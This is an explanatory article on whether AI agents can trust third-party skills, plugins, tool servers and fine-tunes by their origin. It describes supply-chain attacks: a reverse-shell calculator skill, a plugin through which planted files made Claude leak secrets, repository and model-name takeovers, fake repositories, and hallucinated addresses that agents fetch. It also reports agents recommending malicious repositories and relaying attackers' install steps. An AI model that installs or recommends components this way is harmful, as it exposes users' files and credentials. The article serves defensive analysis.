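# Should AI agents trust skills, plugins and fine-tunes by where they came from?

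## What does it mean to trust an AI component because of its origin?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, read and edit files, and call online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples, both used largely for programming. People extend agents with components, which here means anything written by a third party, whether instructions, tools, or a file that alters the model itself. The author is often a stranger, so users tend to decide whether to trust a component by its origin, meaning who published it, which marketplace (a public catalogue of components) lists it, or what address it came from.

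Vendors encourage users to trust components by their origin. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced skills, advises installing them only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others before use. Auditing seems to be rare. Benjamin Kapner of the software company Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that most developers install add-ons for Claude Code without first looking at the source code. He gives no figures, but developers can usually go from search to first use without having to look at it.

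### One skill, from search to first use

A skill is a folder containing written instructions for an agent, in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts the agent can run. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents a real skill named math-calculator, which is described as helping with arithmetic.

A user who wants such a skill can browse a marketplace. One listing, skills.sh's *Find Skills* (2026), shows 3,900 installs, 86,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and the date the skill first appeared. GitHub users star a whole repository (a project's files and their history), so a high count may be due to something else in it. A user can't tell from these figures what the skill's files do. The agent can also search for skills. Vercel's *find-skills* is a skill that tells the agent how to find others and, if the user wants to proceed, to install them with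 a command that skips the confirmation prompts.

Installing a plain skill mostly means copying a folder to disk. The next time the agent starts, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, allows descriptions of up to 1,024 characters. A stranger can therefore put that much text in front of the model in every session, even if nobody ever uses the skill.

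When the user then asks for a calculation, the model matches the request to the skill's description and reads all of SKILL.md, which then works as part of its instructions. In Claude Code, the text stays in the conversation for later requests. The skill's author can also mark a line in SKILL.md as a command. On the user's own machine, Claude Code normally runs that command and inserts its output before the model sees the file.

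Finally, the instructions tell the agent to run a script. Anthropic's current documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, labels the script in a sample folder "executed, not loaded", meaning that the model need only see the result. This saves space in the model's working memory, but it also means that a script can run when neither the user nor the model has read it. In the calculator that Liu and colleagues found, calculate.py contained a reverse shell, a connection out to an attacker's computer that lets the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

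The script runs with the user's permissions, so it can open anything the user can, such as documents, saved passwords or the keys to a company's cloud account. An agent may ask before it runs a command, but the user learns very little about the contents of calculate.py from a request to run it. The skill's author can also prevent some of these requests by using a field in SKILL.md to list tools that the agent may use without asking during that turn. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Anthropic's cloud sessions are safer because they run in an isolated container, away from the user's disk.

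### The four kinds of component

Skills are the easiest kind to inspect, because they consist of prose and ordinary scripts. The other three are harder in different ways.

A plugin is an installable package that bundles skills, tool servers or both. Plugins for Claude Code can also contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of every session, without the model deciding to run them. Kapner points out that a skill in a plugin may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, and that the user agreed to install the plugin but didn't approve each of these steps. Anthropic does show a list of the parts before installation, though for a plugin from a local or custom marketplace the screen may show only a notice that the parts will be discovered at installation. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains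 that Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format, leaves publisher identity and signatures to each client (the application that runs the agent), so the format doesn't determine which publishers to trust.

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. According to MCP guidance, some tool servers are downloaded programs that run on the user's machine with the same privileges as the client. Others run on someone else's machine, and the user sees only descriptions and replies. The MCP *Specification* (2025) classes tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool may do anything a program can do. Server developers can attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only", but the protocol's maintainers wrote on the MCP blog (2026) that a server can carry that label and still delete the user's files.

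A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further for a purpose. It may ship as a complete model or as an adapter, a small file of extra weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. That is why adapters are easy to train and share. Anyone can open the file, but it contains only numbers, and no one can tell from reading them how the model will now act.

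| Component | Can a person read it? | Does it run code? | Can it change after installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | Yes, if it has scripts or tells the agent to run commands | Yes, through edits and updates |
| Plugin | Mostly, apart from any remote server it connects to | Yes, including hooks that start on their own | Yes, through updates, which may be automatic |
| Tool server | A local one, if its author publishes the source; a remote one, no | Yes, on the user's machine or the operator's | A local one through updates; a remote one at any moment |
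| Adapter | No | Normally not, though some file formats can carry code that runs on loading | The file stays the same, but software that fetches it by name may pick up a newer one |

The last column deserves more attention, because a component can change after it is adopted. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up an edited SKILL.md within the same session, so any program that can write to the folder can change the agent's instructions. A skill can also tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page, which the page's owner can rewrite without any change to the installed files. For remote tool servers, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the set of available tools to change and recommends a notification when it does. The server's operator can also change what a tool does while keeping its name and description the same, and that triggers no notification.

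### Four questions inside "trusted source"

Someone who calls a source trusted may be making a claim about any of four things: who published the component, whether this is the file they published, whether the publisher is well-meaning and competent, and how the component will behave when it runs. Computer security has good tools for checking the first two, and people who have checked them can easily become too confident about the other two.

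The basic tool is the hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical. A digital signature links a file to a key. The publisher computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but they can't tell who the holder is unless someone has connected the key to a name.

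Now suppose the calculator's author had signed it under a verified name. The name, signature and hash are all correct, so the user has the author's real file, but it still opens a reverse shell. Confirming who published the script and that the file is theirs doesn't show what the author intended or what the script does. It does give the victim a named person to complain about, which may deter some authors.

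Good intentions don't guarantee safe behaviour either. Kapner recounts a case that the firm Pluto Security disclosed about Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel that the model treated as trusted, so anyone who could plant a file in a project could steer the agent of a Hookify user who opened that project. In tests, all five planted files led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak secrets. Nothing in the account suggests that Hookify's developers meant harm. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed because the user had already chosen to trust the folder.

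The engineer Nik Kale writes in a guest article for VentureBeat that an operator can pass every check on the day of publication, then alter the server weeks later so that it steals the data users send. The signature still matches because the signed file never changed. He compares this with the web in the early 2000s, when certificates gave strong assurance of a site's identity but did not show whether the site deserved trust. The comparison seems fair, although Kale is arguing for a particular remedy, a checking program between agent and server, and his article does not measure how often such changes happen.

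Pinning, which means recording a component's exact version or hash so that the agent loads only that version, deals with part of this. According to Anthropic documentation from July 2026, the catalogue of Anthropic's community marketplace ties each plugin to one specific commit, a saved state of its repository that a hash identifies. Kapner's complaint that Claude Code's marketplace has no pinning is therefore too sweeping. But the protection depends on what is pinned. The name of a development branch points to whatever its maintainers added last, and someone with enough access can move even a release tag to different code. A plugin that records a tool server's address fixes the address but not what the server runs.

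### Why there is always a default

Default trust is the permission a component gets before anyone has examined that particular component. Software always has such a default, because it has to do something when a new component arrives. The default can range from generous permission to refusing everything unexamined.

There are too many components for people to examine each one first. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026, about three months after skills appeared in Claude Code. Neither registry vetted what it listed. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need roughly eight years of full-time work to read them all, and the first updates would arrive within days. The researchers did most of the sorting with software and reviewed by hand only the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously in a test environment. Anyone can add to the supply,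 since according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, a new marketplace needs only a repository or web address with a catalogue file in the right format. A single choice can also bring in several components, because Claude Code installs any other plugins that the chosen one depends on.

Leaving the decision to the user often still produces a default, which is to trust whatever the user installs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol observed in March 2026 that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. A component from an unknown account then gets about the same permissions as one from the user's own employer. For origin to matter, the user or the agent needs a way to decide which claims about origin to believe.

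### Three ways to decide which origins to believe

Older software offers three models. Each of them connects a key, or something like a key, to a name.

Trust on first use means accepting what you see on first contact, remembering it, and objecting only if it later changes. SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, works this way. On the first connection, it shows a fingerprint (a hash) of the computer's key, and most people type "yes" to accept it. SSH then stores the key and warns the user if the key is different on a later connection.

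A central authority is a body that everyone trusts to say who a publisher is or whether a component is acceptable. Web browsers, for example, come with a list of certificate authorities. When a customer opens their bank's website, the browser checks that one of those authorities has signed a certificate linking the site's key to its address.

A web of trust has no central authority. Participants vouch for one another, and each user decides whom to believe based on who has vouched for them. Users of PGP, an email encryption program from 1991, check each other's identity, often in person, and sign each other's keys. Someone who gets a message from a stranger can then check whether people they already trust have signed the stranger's key. The signer vouches that the key belongs to the person it names, not that the person is honest or careful.

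## How much does origin reveal about whether a component is safe?

Connecting a component to a publisher, as all three models do, improves safety only if some publishers' components are safer than others' and users can tell which publishers those are. The value of origin as evidence depends on how many components are malicious and how much more often honest components carry a given mark of origin than malicious ones do. Several teams have tried to count malicious skills, with very different results.

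### How many skills are malicious?

Estimates run from about one skill in 600 to nearly one in two. At the low end, Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they collected, or 0.16%. Their software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords, and picked out 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated container, with fake keys as bait. A skill that behaved suspiciously there counted as malicious only if two researchers independently judged it to be.

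This procedure rarely flags a harmless skill as malicious, but it misses many malicious ones. Liu and colleagues re-examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates. About 93% contained dormant triggers, meaning code that waits for a condition that hadn't occurred within the minute, and another 2% were attacks that needed more than one session. If every dormant trigger hid an attack, which is unlikely, the malicious share would be about 4%. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

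*Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. That is twelve times Liu's share, partly because of where and when the skills were collected. They came from ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, in early February 2026, when attackers were flooding it with malicious skills. Another security firm, Koi Security, had just counted 341 among 2,857 on ClawHub. The Snyk team also counted each copy under a new name as a separate skill, and one attacker had uploaded more than 40 that followed the same pattern. The 76 is still not a full count, because the team ran out of time to check everything its scanner had flagged.

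The largest count is by the antivirus company ESET (2026), which analysed about 900,000 skills between March and May 2026 and found over 3,000 malicious ones, or roughly 0.33%. It called another 25,000 suspicious, meaning that a minor change could make them harmful. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) describes a significant rise in malicious skills, from about 600 to over 3,000, but the number of skills ESET had scanned grew much faster, from about 60,000 to about 900,000, so the malicious share fell from around 1% to roughly 0.33%.

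Researchers also disagree about what to call malicious. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model read every file of 6,309 skills, and it rated 5.4% of them malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools, published openly as such. Security testers have legitimate uses for tools of this kind, and Liu and colleagues counted most of them as benign. On skillsmp, a marketplace both teams studied, Liu's team confirmed 0.19% of skills as malicious, while Pandey's found some sign of a threat in 6.6%. Most of this 35-fold gap probably comes from the teams' different standards of evidence, though the studies were also half a year apart and Pandey's team left out the most and least popular skills.

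Skills that conceal what they do matter most to an ordinary user. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reports 82 that hid a malicious payload behind legitimate-looking functions. Many others made no attempt to hide their purpose and used words like "stealer".

The highest figures come from marketplaces' own scanners, which flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Context Matters*, 2026). Reliable scanners should flag roughly the same skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues found little overlap when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, while all five flagged only 33.

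One reason is that the scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines, with SkillSpector, which uses a language model to look for problems such as excessive authority. Of the skills that ClawHub itself had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. False alarms also inflate the totals. Suppose that 0.33% of skills are malicious and that a scanner catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only about one in sixteen flagged skills would then be malicious.

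### What the surrounding repository adds

A script that collects passwords is alarming on its own, but much less so in the repository of a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious alongside the project they came from. They started with 8,153 pairs of skill and repository that had raised a serious alarm in both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based analysis. After some exclusions, they drew 3,000 pairs at random and were able to download 2,887. A model compared each skill with the repository's code and README (the project's description of itself) and judged whether the repository as a whole looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

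This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 skills are safe. To save money, the model read at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. An attacker who writes a skill can also write a README to match it. In the 15 remaining cases, the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill inside a respectable-looking repository would apparently have passed. Liu and colleagues found a skill that might well have passed, a near-exact copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill with three added lines that uploaded the user's files to an attacker.

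Holzbauer and colleagues checked their result by hand on 20 repositories. Two researchers judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. This is reassuring, but a sample that small could easily contain no malicious repositories even if 10% of them were malicious overall. The study also had to leave out ClawHub, where other teams had found many malicious skills, because skills there have no GitHub repository to read.

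The content of the repositories resolved the alarms. Their age, size, popularity and activity were much the same as in a random set of 1,500 other repositories. That doesn't prove such details are useless for spotting attackers, because if most flagged skills are benign, we would expect their repositories to look ordinary.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a mark of origin is worth:

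P(malicious | badge) = P(badge | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(badge)

The vertical bar means "given". Imagine a marketplace with 100,000 components, of which 330 are malicious, matching ESET's 0.33%. Suppose 30% of the honest components and 3% of the malicious ones carry a badge, such as "verified publisher" (both percentages are invented). About 29,900 honest components and 10 malicious ones then have the badge. A badged component picked at random has a 0.033% chance of being malicious, a tenth of the risk across the whole marketplace.

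Even a small risk per component adds up, because users install many components. If each one has a probability p of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious component in 100 installs is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This is about 28% for a user who ignores the badge and about 3% for one who installs only badged components. The table gives the results for the lower and higher counts.

| Malicious share at the start | Risk of one badged component | At least one bad in 100 installs, ignoring the badge | At least one bad in 100 installs, badged only |
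|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 0.016% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.33% (ESET) | 0.033% | 28% | 3.3% |
| 1.9% (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | 0.19% | 85% | 18% |

In every row, the risk is about ten times lower for a component with the badge, because honest components are ten times as likely as malicious ones to have it. A rarer badge, on 3% of honest components and 0.3% of malicious ones, would be just as reassuring where it appeared. A missing badge is much weaker evidence, since 0.46% of the components without one are malicious, only slightly more than in the marketplace as a whole.

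The calculation wrongly assumes that users pick components at random. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top tenth of skills on ClawHub received 47% of all downloads. The risk per install therefore depends heavily on whether attackers' skills get into that top tenth, which a count of listings can't show.

Most real marks of origin are weaker evidence than the imagined badge. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.8% of ClawHub's listings name an owner. Malicious skills have named owners too, so having one is almost no evidence that a skill is safe.

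Popularity predicts safety a little better, but not reliably. In Pandey's sample from ClawHub, 4.6% of the least downloaded skills showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% of the most downloaded. On skillsmp, which counts stars instead of downloads, there was no trend. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of tool servers, also reports no correlation between a server's stars and its security problems.

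Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but this is weak evidence that popular skills are safer. If 0.33% of skills are malicious, a random sample of 100 will contain none 72% of the time. Snyk (2026) also says that it tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, which made this result more likely. The researchers advise against relying on popularity, because attackers can inflate download counts.

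### When the wrong publishers want the badge

The tenfold benefit depends on attackers rarely getting the badge. If 30% of malicious components had it, the same share as among honest ones, the risk of a badged component would be 0.33%, the same as without the badge. If 60% had it, the risk would double to 0.66%, and users would be safer avoiding badged components.

A trusted label can lead to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people its maker least wants. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A trusted label appeals most to publishers who would otherwise be distrusted, and an attacker may gain more from it than an honest hobbyist who gives software away. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the economist Michael Spence's answer to this problem to networks of agents: a signal is credible only if those who don't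 deserve it can't easily imitate it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured the effect on websites. In the 2000s many sites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited sites and looked up which ones TRUSTe listed as members. He judged the sites' behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and checked for spyware.

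Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites. Complex sites have more ways to fail, and their owners may also be more likely to want a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and adjusted for traffic and type of site. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

Edelman attributes this to lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, charged them up to $7,999 a year and had revoked two certificates in ten years. The membership also seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members earned the seal users' trust, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice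 the change. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards distrust. It also said that one of the sites Edelman named was never certified and was listed as a member because of a database error. More than half of the 50 bad sites would have to be such listing errors to close the gap between sites with and without the seal, and SiteAdvisor tested both groups in the same way.

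A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and unwanted software, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts this but argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. In any case, the US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and settled the case with an order against the company.

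BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed. Tougher checks would be expected to have this effect, but the numbers are so small that the advantage could be due to chance. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

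Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. If a badge for agent components worked equally badly, a component with the badge would have a risk of about 0.74%, rather than 0.33%. Attackers already give users false reassurance. The most prolific publisher in Liu's study impersonated 85 brands, and every one of its skills told users that their credentials were never transmitted, while installing software from the attacker's server. Any badge will also become more attractive to attackers as more agents rely on it. Xiong and Zhang warn against building downloads or stars into a permanent score for much the same reason.

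### The case for relying on origin, and the case against

Accountability is one reason to rely on origin. A company that sells software under its own name can lose customers and its reputation, and a victim can sue it. But the threat of these losses deters only publishers who can't easily start again under another name. According to Snyk, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub in February 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills there to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Nobody could have told those accounts from honest newcomers beforehand.

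The same figures are the best evidence that a publisher's track record matters. Malicious skills cluster by publisher, and one publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed. When one of a publisher's skills turns out to be malicious, it makes sense to distrust all the others. Good records are harder to use because most publishers have barely any record. The median publisher in Pandey's sample had one skill.

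People can't read every skill, but software can, and Holzbauer and colleagues paid only about a cent for each repository check. At that price, checking all of ESET's 900,000 skills would cost less than $9,000. But cheap inspection still misses too much. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing any scanner results, then weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they drew the sample. The best of three scanners caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the other two caught 22% and 25%.

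A clean result from the best scanner therefore only about halves the odds that a reviewer would object to a skill, while the imagined badge cuts the odds of malice tenfold. The comparison is rough because the reviewers also flagged skills that were careless rather than malicious. Scanners will probably improve as the models behind them do, and origin will then matter less as a substitute for inspection.

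Critics of relying on origin reply that components from good publishers can also be harmful, because attackers can take over a publisher's accounts or build systems. *ToolFlood* (2026) cites two cases from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their usual names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. *ToolFlood* also notes that such incidents show these attacks are possible but do not show that they are common.

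Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,306 skills as benign in intent but highly or critically exposed, meaning they could do serious damage if something went wrong. That is four times the number of flagged skills with the same exposure. A good origin is therefore not enough to treat a component as safe. But unknown publishers also make mistakes and lose control of their accounts, so these cases don't show that a component from an unknown source is just as safe.

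The other complaint is that most unknown publishers are honest. In the worked example, refusing every component without a badge keeps out 320 malicious components and almost 70,000 honest ones, or about 218 honest ones for each malicious one. Whether that is too many depends on what the user stands to lose. Someone who wants a calculator needs only one and loses almost nothing by choosing one with a badge, while a single reverse shell could expose everything on the computer. Users with unusual needs lose more, because only an unknown publisher may offer what they want. New publishers lose too, because they can't build a track record if nobody installs their work.

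## Can an agent tell who a component really comes from?

The calculations so far depend on the user or the agent identifying the origin correctly. If an agent mistakes a stranger's repository for a well-known company's, the company's good record only makes the stranger's code look safer. This can happen because an old address has a new owner, a copy looks like the original, the model made up the address, or it accepted the author's description without checking it.

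### Addresses that outlive their owners

A repository's address on GitHub combines the owner's account name with the repository's name, for example alice/calculator. If Alice renames her account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. Links, scripts and marketplace listings keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. But the name "alice" is now free. In a name takeover, someone else registers it and creates another repository called calculator, which ends the redirect. The old address then leads to the newcomer's files, and the people and programs that use it get no warning.

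GitHub prevents some takeovers by permanently retiring certain combinations of owner and repository name. According to GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), it does this only for repositories above a certain level of use, because retiring every old name would inconvenience users. The security company Checkmarx puts the threshold at 100 clones (Git copies) at the time of renaming. A project below the threshold at that time may later gain many users through its old address and still be unprotected. Checkmarx also found a flaw in the mechanism, since fixed, that exposed more than 10,000 packages to takeover. An attacker had already used a similar flaw to hijack PHP packages with millions of downloads.

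Marketplaces that only link to GitHub have the same weakness. ClawHub distributes skills from its own servers, but the command-line tools of skills.sh and SkillsDirectory download them from GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether anyone could take over the repositories these two marketplaces link to. They registered abandoned account names and typed each old repository name into GitHub's form for creating a new one, which shows whether the name is available. They did not create the repositories, so the existing redirects kept working.

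Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 listed skills depended on them. Most had few users; the median on skills.sh was 25 downloads, although one skill had 2,032. Seven is a tiny share of the roughly 10,000 repositories the two marketplaces linked to, but the team tested only those with at least five stars because GitHub account registration can't be automated. The researchers have kept the account names so that attackers can't use them.

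A later count of hijacked skills is nearly eight times as high as the one by Holzbauer's team. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 post by the security company AIR, summarizes the company's earlier research on what it calls SkillJacking. It reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The marketplaces had grown in the meantime, and AIR may have searched more widely. The summary doesn't make clear whether criminals or AIR's own researchers hijacked the skills, and AIR has a commercial interest in alarming numbers because it sells a vetted marketplace. But even the lower count shows that a skill can stay listed after its publisher has lost control of the repository address.

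Fine-tunes have the same problem. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, identifies each model by an author's name and a model name, and developers often write that pair directly into their software. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways the pair can become available to someone else. If an organisation deletes its account, its models disappear and programs that request them get an error, which alerts the developer. If the organisation first transfers its models to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects the requests and the programs keep working. In both cases anyone can then register the old organisation's name and upload a model under the same pair. Programs that request the pair will get the new model, even if a redirect was in place.

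Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models. Its catalogue still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts, with a green tick to show that Google had verified they could run there. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under it and deployed the model through Vertex AI. This gave them access to the container in which the model ran, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry had the same weakness.

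Google's tick had stayed with the name after the files behind it changed. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked their deployment. These scans protect Google's customers, but Saraf and Balassiano found reusable model names in thousands of open-source projects, which don't run such scans for developers.

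### Copies that pass for the original

An attacker who can't get the original address can register a similar one. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit, with about 7,600 malicious repositories under some 6,600 GitHub profiles. More than 800 posed as skills or tool servers. One used the name of a skill collection that has over 67,000 stars. The copy had 63, which could look respectable to someone who had never seen the original. Another belonged to a profile that closely copied an established developer's, with a name that differed by one character. Anyone who followed the instructions in the project descriptions would download an archive and run its contents, installing a program that steals passwords and active logins.

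Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public catalogues. Some of the catalogues copied the attacker's project description, including the download link. A user who checks a repository against a catalogue may think that two sources agree, when the attacker wrote the text in both.

It is harder to tell how many people the campaign harmed. Island measured over 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but that total covers the whole campaign, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Some people will also have downloaded a file without ever running it.

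Agents found the fakes without anyone giving them a link. Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude searched the web, followed the results through a marketplace to GitHub and opened two repositories, one harmless and one from the campaign. It recommended the harmless one but offered the other as an alternative. It also repeated the attacker's instructions, which included clicking past any Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude examined the malicious repository more closely, noticed suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

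When Island asked Gemini for a free tool server for Walmart, the first result was a malicious repository. ChatGPT named the same repository as the best place to start. The repository had only five stars in Island's list, so popularity can't explain the choice. Island selected these examples and doesn't report how often each agent failed, so we can't tell how likely an ordinary user is to get such a recommendation. Island also asked for free versions of specific products, which is what the campaign was offering.

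Search engines make the same mistake. The developer Orchid (2026), in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, describes searching Bing for a personal project and finding a stranger's copy of it. The copy had the same name, description and history, with one addition, a link to an archive in the README. The page listed Orchid as a contributor because Git stores authors' names in a project's history, which the attackers had copied. Every few hours they deleted the addition and submitted it again, which probably made the project look recently maintained. About six weeks after Orchid complained, GitHub removed this copy and another that Orchid had reported. Orchid then wrote a script that found 10,000 repositories with the same pattern, some of which may belong to Island's campaign.

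Other copies are advertised as better than the original. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that attackers had been publishing "improved" versions of popular skills since July, and that AIR found the campaign still active in November. AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware, 413 of them forks (copies made within GitHub). Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attackers had altered them with a stolen access token. An agent that checked the owner's name on one of those 20 would have seen the real developer's name and still loaded the malware.

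An attacker can also exploit a repository's good reputation without copying its name. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a test in which AIR got its own skill into a repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The repository's stars then made the new skill look trusted too. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement, and says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents. The skill was designed to be harmless and collected only the user's email address.

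### Names that models make up

When a user tells a coding agent to fetch "librepods", the agent has only part of the address. It also needs the owner's name, which people seldom remember. If the agent guesses the owner instead of looking it up, it may produce an address that nobody has registered, and an attacker who expects that guess can register the address first.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, from "hallucination", the term for things a model makes up. They asked six models for the addresses of GitHub projects, choosing ones that had been trending because many people would be asking for them. For recent, popular projects, the models named the wrong owner in 92% of cases. A model can't have learned the owner of a project that appeared after its training ended, so new projects should remain hard for better models too, unless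 the agent checks.

The team then planted repositories at the addresses the models tended to invent and tested complete applications. In 20 attempts each, the coding tool Windsurf fetched the planted repository every time, the command-line version of Cursor 17 times, and GitHub Copilot and the main version of Cursor seven times each. Fetching it didn't always lead to harm, and the planted instructions achieved their purpose in 20% to 65% of all attempts, depending on the coding tool.

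The results were worse for skills. When Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw and two similar assistants to install skills, the assistants fetched a planted skill in at least eight of ten attempts. The attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts, depending on the assistant, the model and the aim of the attack.

These rates describe what happens when an attacker has picked a good target. The main tests on coding tools centred on a single project, and companies have since replaced several of the models. The paper gives the highest rate of invented repository addresses as 85% in its abstract but 100% in its introduction. The overall finding holds either way, since different applications using different models all fetched files from addresses the user had never given them.

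*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models often invent the same skill names repeatedly, which makes those names useful to attackers. A model asked for a recommendation ten times might give the same nonexistent skill almost eight times, and models from different companies often invented the same name. An attacker who registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in one of the study's experiments. FakeGit's operators set up 15 times that many repositories. About 15% of the distinct invented names matched real packages in npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python, which suggests that models reuse familiar package names when recommending skills.

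The same researchers tested whether an invented name could lead to an installation. They chose a name that Claude Code tended to invent, for which no skill existed, and published a harmless skill under it on GitHub. Claude Code recommended the skill, and when the researchers told it to go ahead, it searched GitHub, found their new repository and installed it. This was a single demonstration in an isolated environment, but it shows the main weakness, which is that the agent took a matching name as proof that it had found the right skill.

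Spira and colleagues build on earlier research into software packages that models invent while writing code. An attacker registers a package under the invented name, and the harm comes when somebody installs it. With a skill or repository, the agent may read the attacker's instructions and act on them while still working on the user's request, so the user has less time to notice the mistake.

### What the author says about the component

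Even when every address is correct, an agent still has to choose between components, and it relies heavily on text that their authors wrote. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) measured how much the wording matters by changing only the text of SKILL.md in 100 popular skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories such as email and travel.

In one experiment, researchers wrote a second version of each skill that did the same thing but had a more persuasive description. An agent then saw both versions side by side and chose one for a task. On average across four models, the agents chose the more persuasive version in 77.6% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if the wording made no difference.

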